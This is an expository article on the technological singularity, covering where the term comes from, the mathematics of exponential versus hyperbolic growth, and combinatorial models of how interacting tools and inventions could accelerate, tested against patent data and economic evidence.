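# Whether the technological singularity is a useful concept, and whether interacting AI tools grow exponentially in power

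## What "technological singularity" means, and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present models to predict. Most versions of the idea rely on artificial intelligence (AI), because progress would no longer depend on the pace of human inventors once machines could invent better machines. A related argument is that tools working together have uses that none of them has alone, so a growing stock of connected tools might gain power exponentially, or faster, until ordinary prediction fails. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, but people who discuss these arguments often treat "exponential" and "singular" as near-synonyms. Much of the dispute about the technological singularity depends on the distinction between them.

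### Where the term comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He did not record which of them chose the word. The sentence is about the general acceleration of technology and changes in ways of living, and does not mention intelligent machines.

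Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism and a different name. He used "intelligence explosion" to mean a runaway process in which machines design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities at all, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no growth rate in the passage that defines the explosion, so it could follow any of several curves.

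The phrase "technological singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who first used it on a panel in 1982. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is Vinge's January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The column compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity more precisely as the point, brought about by superhuman intelligence, where "our models must be discarded". It lists several routes to that intelligence, including one directly relevant to interacting tools, in which a large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman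 entity.

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) used "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He derived this idea from his "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that biological and then technological evolution speeds itself up. He explained the mathematical sense of "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, but he did not apply that sense to his forecast, in which growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The book's *Epilogue* (Kurzweil, 2005) repeats that no measurable quantity becomes infinite. A year later, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past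 from outside, rather than a point of infinity.

### Four growth curves

A single equation covers three of the four curves that matter here. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it as the standard starting point for models of AI that improves AI:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that is growing, and dA/dt is its growth rate. The constant k is positive, and the exponent p sets how strongly A's current size affects that rate.

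When p = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. The quantity gains the same amount in every period, so dA/dt = k and A = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting value. For example, a wall grows linearly if a worker adds a hundred bricks every hour.

When p = 1, growth is exponential. A grows in proportion to its current size, so dA/dt = kA and A = A₀e^(kt). Money at compound interest grows this way. The percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. If A starts at 1 and doubles once per period, the formula reduces to 2^t.

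When p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, p = 2, the equation is dA/dt = kA², so A = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kA₀). The starting value A₀ and the constant k determine the date T, at which the formula divides by zero.

Logistic growth adds a braking term to exponential growth, so the rate of increase is proportional both to the current amount A and to the room left below a ceiling K: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). When A is 1% of the ceiling, the brake removes 1% of the growth, which hardly anyone would notice. At half the ceiling, it removes half. After that, each period adds less than the one before, and the curve flattens out just under K.

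The table gives one example of each, all starting from 1. The hyperbola has k = 1/10, so its date T is 10. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and the same k as the exponential.

| Curve | Formula | t = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 10/(10 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | no value |
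| Logistic | 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 91.2 |

The hyperbola is the lowest of the four curves until it catches the straight line at t = 9. It overtakes the exponential only just after t = 9.99, so its explosive growth comes at the very end. The logistic curve stays close to the exponential for the first few periods but then falls behind, and by t = 10 it is less than a tenth as high.

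### Why an exponential contains no singular point

The exponential curve 2^t has a finite value and a finite slope at every date t, however remote. Its value has 31 digits at t = 100 and 302 digits at t = 1,000. No date on the curve stands out from the others, because 2^(t+1) is always twice 2^t, which makes every stretch of the curve an enlarged copy of the stretch before it. The position of what Kurzweil called the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, depends on the vertical scale of the graph.

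Unlike exponential growth, the function 1/(T − t) exceeds every limit before a fixed time T. It is above a million throughout the last millionth of a time unit before T, and above a billion throughout the last billionth. At T the denominator is zero and the function has no value. Just after T its values are huge negative numbers, which mean nothing if A stands for a stock of tools. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) drew the same contrast between 1/(1 − t) and 2^t, and pointed out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

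In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff devised a thought experiment in which repeated doubling leads to a singularity at a finite date. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), regards it as the most compelling argument for a singularity, which he defines strictly as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that programs running on those computers take over the research. After the first two years, the programs run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sum to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time. The speeds at these doublings, relative to the starting speed, lie on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), where t is the time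 in years. If the doubling time stayed at two years, speed would double only twice in four years.

In the family dA/dt = kA^p, any power above 1, even 1.01, makes A infinite at a finite date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* writes the power as 1 + δ and, for every positive δ, obtains a solution proportional to (T − t) raised to a negative power, where T is that date. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly concluded from a range of models that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Outside this family, Ord considers the equation dA/dt = A log A, in which the feedback is only slightly stronger than proportional. Its solution is a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. One example is 2^(2^t), which equals 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.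 A double exponential outpaces every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date, so evidence of faster-than-exponential growth is not enough to show a finite-time singularity.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field does. The usual interpretation is that a hyperbola may describe part of a process well, but something missing from the formula must come to dominate before the date T.

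The shape of a curve also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity at T also goes to infinity at T. Some changes of measure do remove it, however. If the average time between a machine's failures became infinite on a certain date, its reliability would reach 100 per cent, which is a finite value. The claim that the power of tools grows exponentially therefore has no definite meaning without a specified measure of power.

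### The claim about interacting tools, in five steps

The argument that connected tools lead towards a singularity combines several ideas that appear separately in the works above. It has five steps.

1. More tools give more combinations. Three tools make three pairs and ten tools make 45. If groups of every size from two upwards count, ten tools make 1,013 groups.
2. More combinations give more capability. Some of the new groupings do work that no single tool could do, and the supply of useful groupings keeps growing along with the total.
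3. The tools still work when connected. Each one accepts what the others produce, and the errors, delays and expense of joining them do not consume the gain. Kurzweil counted this among the strengths of machines, a million of which could in his view join together as one and then separate again.
4. Better tools speed up the making of tools. Good's machine that designs machines is the extreme case. Kurzweil described a milder one, in which a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for its own improvement.
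5. The resulting trend can be projected forward. Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware when he wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Tools may combine in thousands of ways, but almost none of the combinations may be useful. Combinations that look useful may fail in practice because one tool makes many mistakes and the next passes them on. Connected tools may work well at everything except making new tools. In that case capability still rises as people add tools, but not through the feedback loop in Good's argument. Even if every step has held so far, that does not justify extending the curve by thirty years, since a logistic curve looks much like an exponential before its growth slows.

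The steps can also be true but too weak to support the conclusion. Let A be the capability of the whole stock of tools, and suppose that A grows at a rate proportional to Aᵖ. Better tools speed up toolmaking whenever p is above 0, but the shape of the growth depends on p. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and only then is there a singular date, at which A would become infinite. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. With p = ½, for instance, A grows as the square of time, which is still faster than linear growth.

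The word "potential", which people commonly use for what is supposed to grow, is also ambiguous. It may mean the number of possible uses, counted as the groupings and sequences in which someone could in principle use the tools, or it may mean the tasks the tools actually complete at a given quality and cost. Counting combinations of tools measures only possible uses. To draw conclusions about what the tools achieve, one must also assume that enough of the combinations are worth having and that the tools work when connected.

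If a small firm with a language model, a search tool and a spreadsheet buys a calendar program, the number of possible groups of two or more tools rises from four to eleven, even if nobody opens the calendar. The number of invoices the firm processes correctly each day may rise, stay the same, or fall while the staff sort out the new connections, and the firm can only find out by counting them.

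## How combining tools could produce accelerating growth

When the small firm bought its calendar program, the number of possible groups of tools almost tripled. Several theorists have built a general account of technology on this kind of arithmetic. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur presented new technologies as combinations of earlier ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, summarise his view that each invention adds to the stock from which people make the next, and that this explains why invention has sped up since the Industrial Revolution. They note that the idea implies faster-than-exponential growth, with a finite-time singularity.

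*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the airplane as a simple example of combining tools. Its inventors joined two existing technologies, the glider and the internal combustion engine. People can also improve a single tool, as generations of toolmakers did with the hand axe. In both cases, Koppl and colleagues see the inventor as a tinkerer who tries whatever is available and keeps what works.

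*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) describes the history that such tinkering has to explain. Human ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago. Cro-Magnons had perhaps several hundred kinds of tool 50,000 to 15,000 years ago, Mesopotamians had perhaps thousands 5,000 years ago, and people today have billions. These are guesses, and the figure for today depends heavily on what counts as a separate kind of tool, but any sensible way of counting would probably show a long period of little growth followed by a steep rise.

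Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that better tools also accelerate growth by making invention faster. He uses Buckminster Fuller's word "ephemeralization" for the tendency to get more output from less effort, material and time. He regards this tendency as self-reinforcing, because efficient technology makes ideas easier to test and spread and leaves more time for research. By his estimate, a courier on horseback moved information at about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph operator at about 3, and the best fibre-optic cables of his day at billions. He also considers the medium that inventors share important. Wikipedia contributors, for example, seldom meet or write to one another, but each can build on what others have written. Improving such a medium helps all its users, including whoever improves it next.

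### Counting pairs and groups

Each of n tools can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. There are 2^n possible groups of any size, because each tool is either in a group or out of it. That total includes the empty group and the n tools on their own.

| Tools | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 55 | 2,048 |
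| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.27 × 10^30 |

An eleventh tool adds ten pairs, but it doubles the number of subsets, because each old subset can now be used with or without the new tool. If the order of use also matters, the numbers are even larger. Someone can use ten tools once each in 3,628,800 different orders.

These formulas depend on n, the number of tools, so growth over time depends on how fast n grows. If a firm adds one tool a month, the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of time, and the number of subsets doubles every month, which is exponential growth. If the number of tools itself doubles every year, the number of pairs roughly quadruples every year, also exponential growth, and the number of subsets grows double exponentially. None of these curves has a singularity, which would require the combinations to increase the rate at which people make new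 tools.

### What a connection is worth

Two well-known rules estimate the value of a communication network by counting possible combinations of its members. Under Metcalfe's law, the value is proportional to the square of the number of members. David Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, derives this from the number of possible connections. Each of N members can reach N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1) connections if each direction counts separately. He then proposes a steeper rule, now known as Reed's law, for networks in which members can form groups such as mailing lists, chat rooms and clubs. Such a network has 2^N − N − 1 possible groups of at least two members, so its value should grow exponentially with its size.

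By "value" Reed means the value of having options. For example, people will buy a phone that can only call the emergency services, even though they hope never to use it. He assumes that the average option is worth about the same however large the network becomes, so the exponential term must eventually become the largest. Suppose one possible group is worth only a billionth as much as the services the network provides to a single member. Once the network has 36 members, all the possible groups together are worth more than all the individual services, and each further member roughly doubles the value of the groups.

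Reed recognised that nobody's spending could keep up with such growth. Members' total money and attention grow only in proportion to N, and all the possible uses of a network compete for them. His law may still help explain what people do with a large network. He pointed out that early Internet users mostly logged in to a few shared computers, that email between pairs of people later came to dominate, and that newsgroups and mailing lists then took over much of the traffic. But a shift in how people use their attention is a much smaller effect than exponential growth in what they get from the network.

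Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, of the University of Minnesota, rejected both laws. They said the error was "the assumption that all connections or all groups are equally valuable" (quoted in Kurzweil Library, *Researchers*, 2005). The abstract of their paper estimates the value of a general network of n members at about n log n (Odlyzko, email, *FYI*, 2005). In the simplest version of the argument, each user is likely to know only about log n of the others (*Exploring Network Economics*, 2011).

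Another version uses Zipf's law, a pattern in which the k-th most valuable item on a list is worth 1/k as much as the top one. Slides from the University of Minnesota (2005) cite it in support of n log n. If a member's contacts follow this pattern, their total value is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n − 1), which is close to the natural logarithm of n. The sum is about 5.2 in a network of 100 people and about 14.4 in a network of a million, so a member who can reach ten thousand times as many people gets less than three times the value.

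The difference is easiest to see when two networks of 1,048,576 (2^20) members each merge. Under Metcalfe's law, merging doubles their combined value. Under n log n, it adds 5%, because the base-2 logarithm rises only from 20 to 21.

*Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), a summary of a magazine article by Odlyzko, Tilly and Bob Briscoe, describes how the law encouraged companies to pursue growth and neglect profit during the Internet boom of the 1990s. Under the law, value grows with the square of a network's size, so it must eventually exceed costs that grow linearly. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006), Metcalfe replied that nobody, including himself and his critics, had ever fitted the law to actual network sizes and values. He called it "a vision thing", mostly applicable to smaller networks approaching critical mass.

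Later work has not settled the matter. In experiments with random networks, *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) found values between n log n and n². *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* (2023) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which data from Facebook and Tencent fitted the square law. Those are two of the world's most successful social networks, so they are a poor guide to networks in general. Neither result supports Reed's exponential law.

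### From pairs to a finite date

Solé and colleagues begin with the simplest model in which combinations feed back into growth. Any two inventions can combine, and every pair has the same chance of producing a new one. With N inventions there are about N²/2 pairs. If a fixed share of them succeeds each year, the stock grows at the rate

dN/dt = μN²

where the constant μ includes the factor of ½. This is the hyperbolic case p = 2 from the family dA/dt = kA^p. Dividing both sides by N² and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives 1/N₀ − 1/N = μt, where N₀ is the starting stock, and therefore

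N = N₀/(1 − μN₀t)

and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(μN₀).

Suppose there are 100 tools at the start and μ is 0.001 a year. At first, the stock grows by ten tools a year, which means about one pair in 500 produces a new tool each year. The first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and the one after that takes fifteen months. There are 1,000 tools after nine years and 10,000 after 9.9, and the formula goes to infinity at ten years.

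The table compares this with two milder rules that start from the same stock and the same 10% growth rate. In the first, growth is proportional to N. In the second, it is proportional to N log N, as it would be if most pairs of tools had little value, which is what Odlyzko and Tilly think about most links in a network.

| Year | Growth proportional to N | To N log N | To N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
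| 5 | 165 | 170 | 200 |
| 9 | 246 | 270 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 269 | 302 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 272 | 306 | no value |

After ten years, the N log N rule gives only about 12% more tools than the plain exponential. Its growth follows Ord's double exponential, so the number of tools never becomes infinite. The singularity in the pairwise model therefore depends on the assumption that the average pair stays equally productive while the number of pairs grows without limit. The model also assumes that trying a pair takes no time or money. At 10,000 tools there are about 50 million pairs, from which inventors must produce 100,000 new tools a year.

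Heylighen reaches the same equation by another route, through population. He adopts a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues in which technology sets the number of people that the Earth can feed, and people improve technology. With H for population and T for the productivity of technology, the model is

dH/dt = a(bT − H)H

dT/dt = cHT

where a, b and c are constants. The first line is logistic growth towards a ceiling of bT. The second makes technical progress proportional both to existing technology and to the number of possible inventors. If population keeps close to its ceiling, H is roughly bT, and the second line becomes dT/dt = bcT². Neither line is explosive by itself, since each gives at most exponential growth when the other quantity stays fixed. The hyperbola comes from the coupling between them.

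The model matched world population closely up to 1962, after which families became smaller and the match ended. Heylighen suggests that the feedback has continued, but that better health and education, rather than a larger population, now increase people's power to invent. That is possible, but it replaces population, which a census can count, with something he admits is difficult to quantify. He lists forecasts of a singularity ranging from 2005 to about 2060 and takes "around 2040" as a rough centre, but he places much less weight on the date than on the qualitative change he expects.

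### The adjacent possible

The pairwise model ignores combinations of three or more tools. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a more general idea, the "adjacent possible", which is everything that does not exist yet but is one step away from what does. He first defined it for chemistry, as the molecules "one reaction step away from the actual" (quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). The idea also applies to technology, since rockets had to exist before anyone could build a space shuttle. Each new thing brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it.

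Koppl and colleagues turned this into what is now the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − ε) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M is the number of different objects, and ε is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that a group of i objects produces something new. The sum runs over all group sizes from two to M, though some versions start at one to include improvements to a single object.

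To see how fast the sum can grow, Cortês and colleagues assume that every group of objects produces a new object and that none disappear. Starting from two objects, the sequence is 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. The next number has about 10^38 digits. This version makes the same objects again at every step, but the sequence still grows very fast when the duplicates are subtracted: 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17.

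This happens because each new object at least doubles the options, since it can replace an existing object in any earlier combination. The time needed to add another object therefore halves with each addition, and the intervals add up to a finite total, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment. Strictly, the equation never reaches infinity, because it advances in whole steps and each step adds a finite number of objects. In continuous time it does diverge, as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also shows. For equal values of αᵢ, the continuous version is close to dM/dt = α2^M, whose solution gains just one object each time the time left before the singularity halves. A stock of 10 objects a year before the singularity would reach 20 only about nine hours before it. The curve turns upward much more sharply than a hyperbola, in which the stock doubles each time the remaining time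 halves.

More realistic success rates delay this explosion but do not prevent it. If each extra object in a combination divides the chance of success by 10, the explosion in the simulations by Cortês and colleagues comes after 18 steps. Dividing by 100 delays it to 144 steps, and dividing by 1,000 delays it to 1,392. Limiting the size of combinations does not prevent the explosion either. If people never combine more than four things, the sum grows roughly as the fourth power of M, and any power above 1 is enough for a singularity in continuous time.

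Steel and colleagues proved a version of this result in which chance decides which groups succeed. If nothing ever disappears, the number of items reaches infinity in finite time with probability 1. Their worked example starts with ten items, and each group of i items produces a new item at a rate of 0.01^i per unit of time. The total rate is about 0.1 new items per unit of time when there are 10 items, 1.7 when there are 100, and almost 21,000 when there are 1,000. The number of items reaches infinity after a mean of 241.73 units of time, with a standard deviation of 12.26.

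Koppl and colleagues used such a model to explain the Industrial Revolution. They allowed combinations of up to four goods and made economic output proportional to the number of different goods. With suitable constants, the model roughly reproduces world output from AD 1 to 2015, so in their view the sudden rise needs no special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because many curves with a long flat start and a late rise could fit the same history. Their runs also start with 50 or 88 different goods in the whole world in AD 1, while Steel and colleagues estimate that Mesopotamia alone had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool three thousand years earlier. M therefore cannot be a literal count of goods, and it is unclear what else it measures. Koppl and colleagues declined to forecast a singularity and said that explaining the past was easier.

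Even if the equation is right, it may be of little use for forecasting. Cortês and colleagues tested a version in which most new objects are improvements to single objects and true combinations are very rare. The number of objects grew exponentially for about 210 steps, to about 17, and then exploded. The exponential stretch showed no sign of the coming explosion. Steady exponential growth in the real world is therefore not evidence that an explosion is coming, because the curve would look the same without the rare combinations.

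All these versions leave out the people needed to combine the tools. Cortês and colleagues suggest a logistic TAP equation, in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations they can make and test, but leave it for future work.

### When old tools fall out of use

Old tools also disappear, as harness shops did after cars arrived. In the equations of Steel and of Cortês and their colleagues, a fixed share of all tools vanishes in each period, but the number of tools can still explode. Steel and colleagues repeated their simulation with a loss of 1% per unit of time. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out, and once a run had about 100 items, the explosion followed quickly. Cortês and colleagues also found that the stock of tools can either explode or die out. In one of their examples, it explodes after 85 steps without losses and after 94 steps with losses of 0.1% per step.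 The critical loss rate is 0.5%. Losses of 1% lead to extinction, while at 0.4999% the stock still explodes, after 686 steps.

In the models of Solé and colleagues, by contrast, old inventions remain in the stock, but inventors draw on them less often as they age. An invention's age is the number of inventions that came after it, not the number of years since it appeared. The two main ingredients of the models are k, the number of earlier inventions that go into each new one, and the rule for how an invention's usefulness declines with age.

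In one rule, an invention's usefulness falls as a power of its age, age^(−γ), where age is the number of later inventions and a larger γ means faster ageing. With γ = ½, an invention with 100 successors is a tenth as likely to enter a new combination as an invention with one successor, and one with 10,000 successors is a hundredth as likely. Usefulness never reaches zero. As long as γ is below 1, the total usefulness of all N inventions is proportional to N^(1−γ). With γ = ½ the total is about 2√N, so 10,000 inventions are about as useful to inventors as 200 new ones.

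Since each new invention draws on this total k times, the growth rate is

dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

A singularity needs an exponent above 1, so k must be greater than 1/(1 − γ). Without ageing (γ = 0), any k above 1 is enough. With γ = ½ the threshold is 2, so combining pairs of inventions gives ordinary exponential growth and combining triples gives a singularity. With γ = ¾ the threshold is 4, so inventors would have to combine at least five earlier inventions each time. Combining more inventions speeds up growth and ageing slows it, but the mathematics doesn't determine which effect will be stronger in practice.

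Under the other rule, usefulness falls exponentially with age, as e^(−γ × age). The total usefulness of all inventions is then (1 − e^(−γN))/γ, which can never exceed 1/γ. While N is small, hardly anything is out of date, so the total is close to N and pairwise combination produces the familiar hyperbolic growth. When N is large, the total stays just below its limit, so N grows at a constant rate. Solé and colleagues compare the obsolete inventions to a black hole that expands at the same speed as the whole stock. The same happens for every k, so there is no singularity even if each invention combines ten others.

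Their worked example, whose constants they chose to resemble the patent record, shows that the early part of the curve can be misleading. It starts with 5,000 inventions in 1750, and γ is two millionths. The hyperbola that approximates the early growth goes to infinity in 2000, but the full equation gives only about 144,000 inventions that year and about two million in 2020. By then the stock is growing by a little under 200,000 a year and has almost stopped accelerating. An observer who fitted a hyperbola in 1960 would have found that it matched the data well, but would have wrongly predicted a date when the number of inventions became infinite.

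This escape from the singularity depends on how Solé and colleagues measure age. If tools instead lose usefulness over calendar time, at a rate of ε a year, the useful stock A follows dA/dt = μA² − εA, which still diverges if A starts above ε/μ. In the example with 100 tools and μ = 0.001, a loss of 5% a year only delays the singularity from year 10 to about year 14, and the loss would have to reach 10% a year to prevent it. The loss rate stays fixed while growth accelerates. But when new inventions make older ones obsolete, faster invention also means faster ageing, so the loss rate rises with growth. Both kinds of ageing occur. Metal parts rust however few inventions there are, while file formats go out of use because newer ones replace them.

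### The forecast from US patents

Solé and colleagues also compared the pairwise model with data, using United States patents from 1835 to 2010 as a stand-in for inventions. They tried different dates for the singularity, fitting the other two constants of the hyperbola each time, and 2027 matched the data best. The fit implies that dN/dt grows as about N^2.14, close to the N² of pure pairwise combination.

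The result depends strongly on which years go into it. When Solé and colleagues plotted the rate of patenting against the number of existing patents, they found three regimes:

- During the Industrial Revolution, the rate was roughly proportional to N, which means exponential growth.
- From then until the 1990s, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression, it was proportional to about the square root of N. Growth was slower than exponential, and a forecast from these years would have contained no singularity at all.
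- From 1990 to 2010, the years of the Internet, it rose faster than N, as a singularity requires.

Only the most recent regime supports the forecast, and the paper describes that regime inconsistently. The exponent is 2 in the text but 3/2 in a figure caption, and the fitted period begins in 1980 in one place and 1950 in another. Solé and colleagues warned that deciding which part of the series to use is "far from simple", because economic conditions and the patent office's policies cause some of the rapid changes. They were also more interested in the conditions for a singularity than in fitting data.

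The official count since 2010 does not follow the hyperbola. The US Patent and Trademark Office numbers its utility patents, the ordinary kind, consecutively. It issued number 8 million in August 2011, 9 million in April 2015, 10 million in June 2018, 11 million in May 2021 and 12 million in June 2024. If the count had followed the fit towards 2027, starting from 8 million in 2011, it would have passed 13 million in June 2018 and 30 million before June 2024. Instead, each of the last three increases of a million took about three years, so growth was nearly linear.

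The model with exponential ageing predicts that late growth follows a straight line, but its match with the patent count does not show that ageing is the cause. Examiners must approve every patent, so if their number and speed change little, the count will rise steadily even while invention accelerates.

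## Whether more combinations bring more capability

A count of inventions gives each one the same weight. In the patent data that Solé and colleagues used, the transistor and a new kind of hair clip each add one to the total. Counts of possible combinations also include the many that nobody has tried. Charles Jones writes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that the economist Paul Romer once presented such counts at a seminar. George Akerlof, another economist, reportedly agreed that the number was huge but asked whether most of the combinations were "like chicken ice cream", possible but not worth making.

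Even if most combinations of AI tools work badly, a few may work very well, and the more combinations there are, the better the best one is likely to be. How much better depends on how common very good combinations are.

### The best of many combinations

Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution. People use only the best recipe they have found, much as they stopped lighting rooms with candles once they had light bulbs.

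After K independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that one more will beat the record is about 1/K. The record therefore lies near the value z that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K. The value of z depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how fast the probability falls as values get higher.

- In a thin, exponential tail, a draw exceeds z with probability e^(−z). Setting this equal to 1/K gives z = ln K.
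- In a heavy, Pareto tail, the probability is z^(−α), which gives z = K^(1/α). City sizes and personal wealth follow this pattern. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Suppose every subset of n tools is a recipe, so K = 2^n. The table shows the typical best value for four distributions. The units differ between rows, so only the growth along each row matters.

| Distribution of values | 10 tools (1,024 recipes) | 20 tools (about a million) | 40 tools (about a trillion) |
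|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Exponential | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about a million |

Each extra tool doubles the number of recipes. With the exponential tail, this adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the best value each time. With the Pareto tail, it multiplies the best value by √2, or about 1.4. If a firm adds one tool a month, its best recipe therefore improves linearly with the exponential tail and exponentially with the Pareto tail. The normal distribution gives slower than linear growth. The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, gives growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

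So even if the count of combinations is correct, the claim that connected tools have exponential potential depends on the tail. The count approximates the best value only when α is close to 1, because K^(1/α) is then close to K. With α = 10, growth is still exponential, but 40 tools give a best value of only 16. If values have a ceiling, as accuracy does at 100 per cent, the value of the best recipe levels off as it approaches that ceiling.

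To explain steady economic growth, Jones modeled the number of tools as growing exponentially, driven by a growing population of researchers. A thin tail in the distribution of recipe values is then enough for steady growth. Going from 40 tools to 80 raises the number of recipes from a trillion to more than a trillion trillion, and with an exponential tail the best value doubles from 28 to 55. Capability grows at the same percentage rate as the number of tools, because the number of recipes grows just fast enough to offset the rarity of good ones. With a normal distribution, capability grows at half that rate. With a lognormal or Pareto distribution, the growth rate keeps rising, but the best value is still finite at every date unless the number of tools becomes infinite.

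All this assumes that the recipes' values are independent, which is doubtful when the recipes are subsets of tools. If a calendar program makes no difference to how well a firm's other tools process invoices, every group that includes the calendar performs as well as the same group without it. Adding the calendar then doubles the number of groups but adds no new draws. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later work, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation decays quickly.

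### Evidence about the tail

With a heavy Pareto tail (α = 2), a recipe that beats the record is on average twice as good as the old one, however good that was. With a thin exponential tail, it is better by 1 unit on average, which is a 14% improvement on a record of 7 but less than 4% on a record of 28. A constant flow of record-breaking ideas can therefore sustain exponential growth if the tail is heavy, but the flow has to keep increasing if the tail is thin.

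The economist Samuel Kortum, who proposed the Pareto version in 1997, pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones found that the number had since risen. In 2019, American inventors received 186,000 US patents, and inventors from all countries received 390,000. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database. Jones concluded that the evidence favours thin tails.

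This evidence is suggestive at best. Changes in the law made patents easier to compare within some periods than across them. The breakthrough count also collapsed during the Second World War, stayed roughly level from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while income per person grew fairly steadily. The data cover a whole economy, and a particular collection of tools could have a different tail. Still, anyone who claims that a slowly growing toolkit has exponential potential is assuming a heavy tail, and the available evidence suggests otherwise.

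### The cost of finding good combinations

In these formulas, K is the number of recipes people have evaluated, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. At one test per second, trying every subset of 40 tools would take about 35,000 years.

The economist Martin Weitzman built his theory of growth around this limit in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, new ideas come from crossing old ones, as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties. Possible crosses soon become too numerous to constrain growth, which then depends on "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

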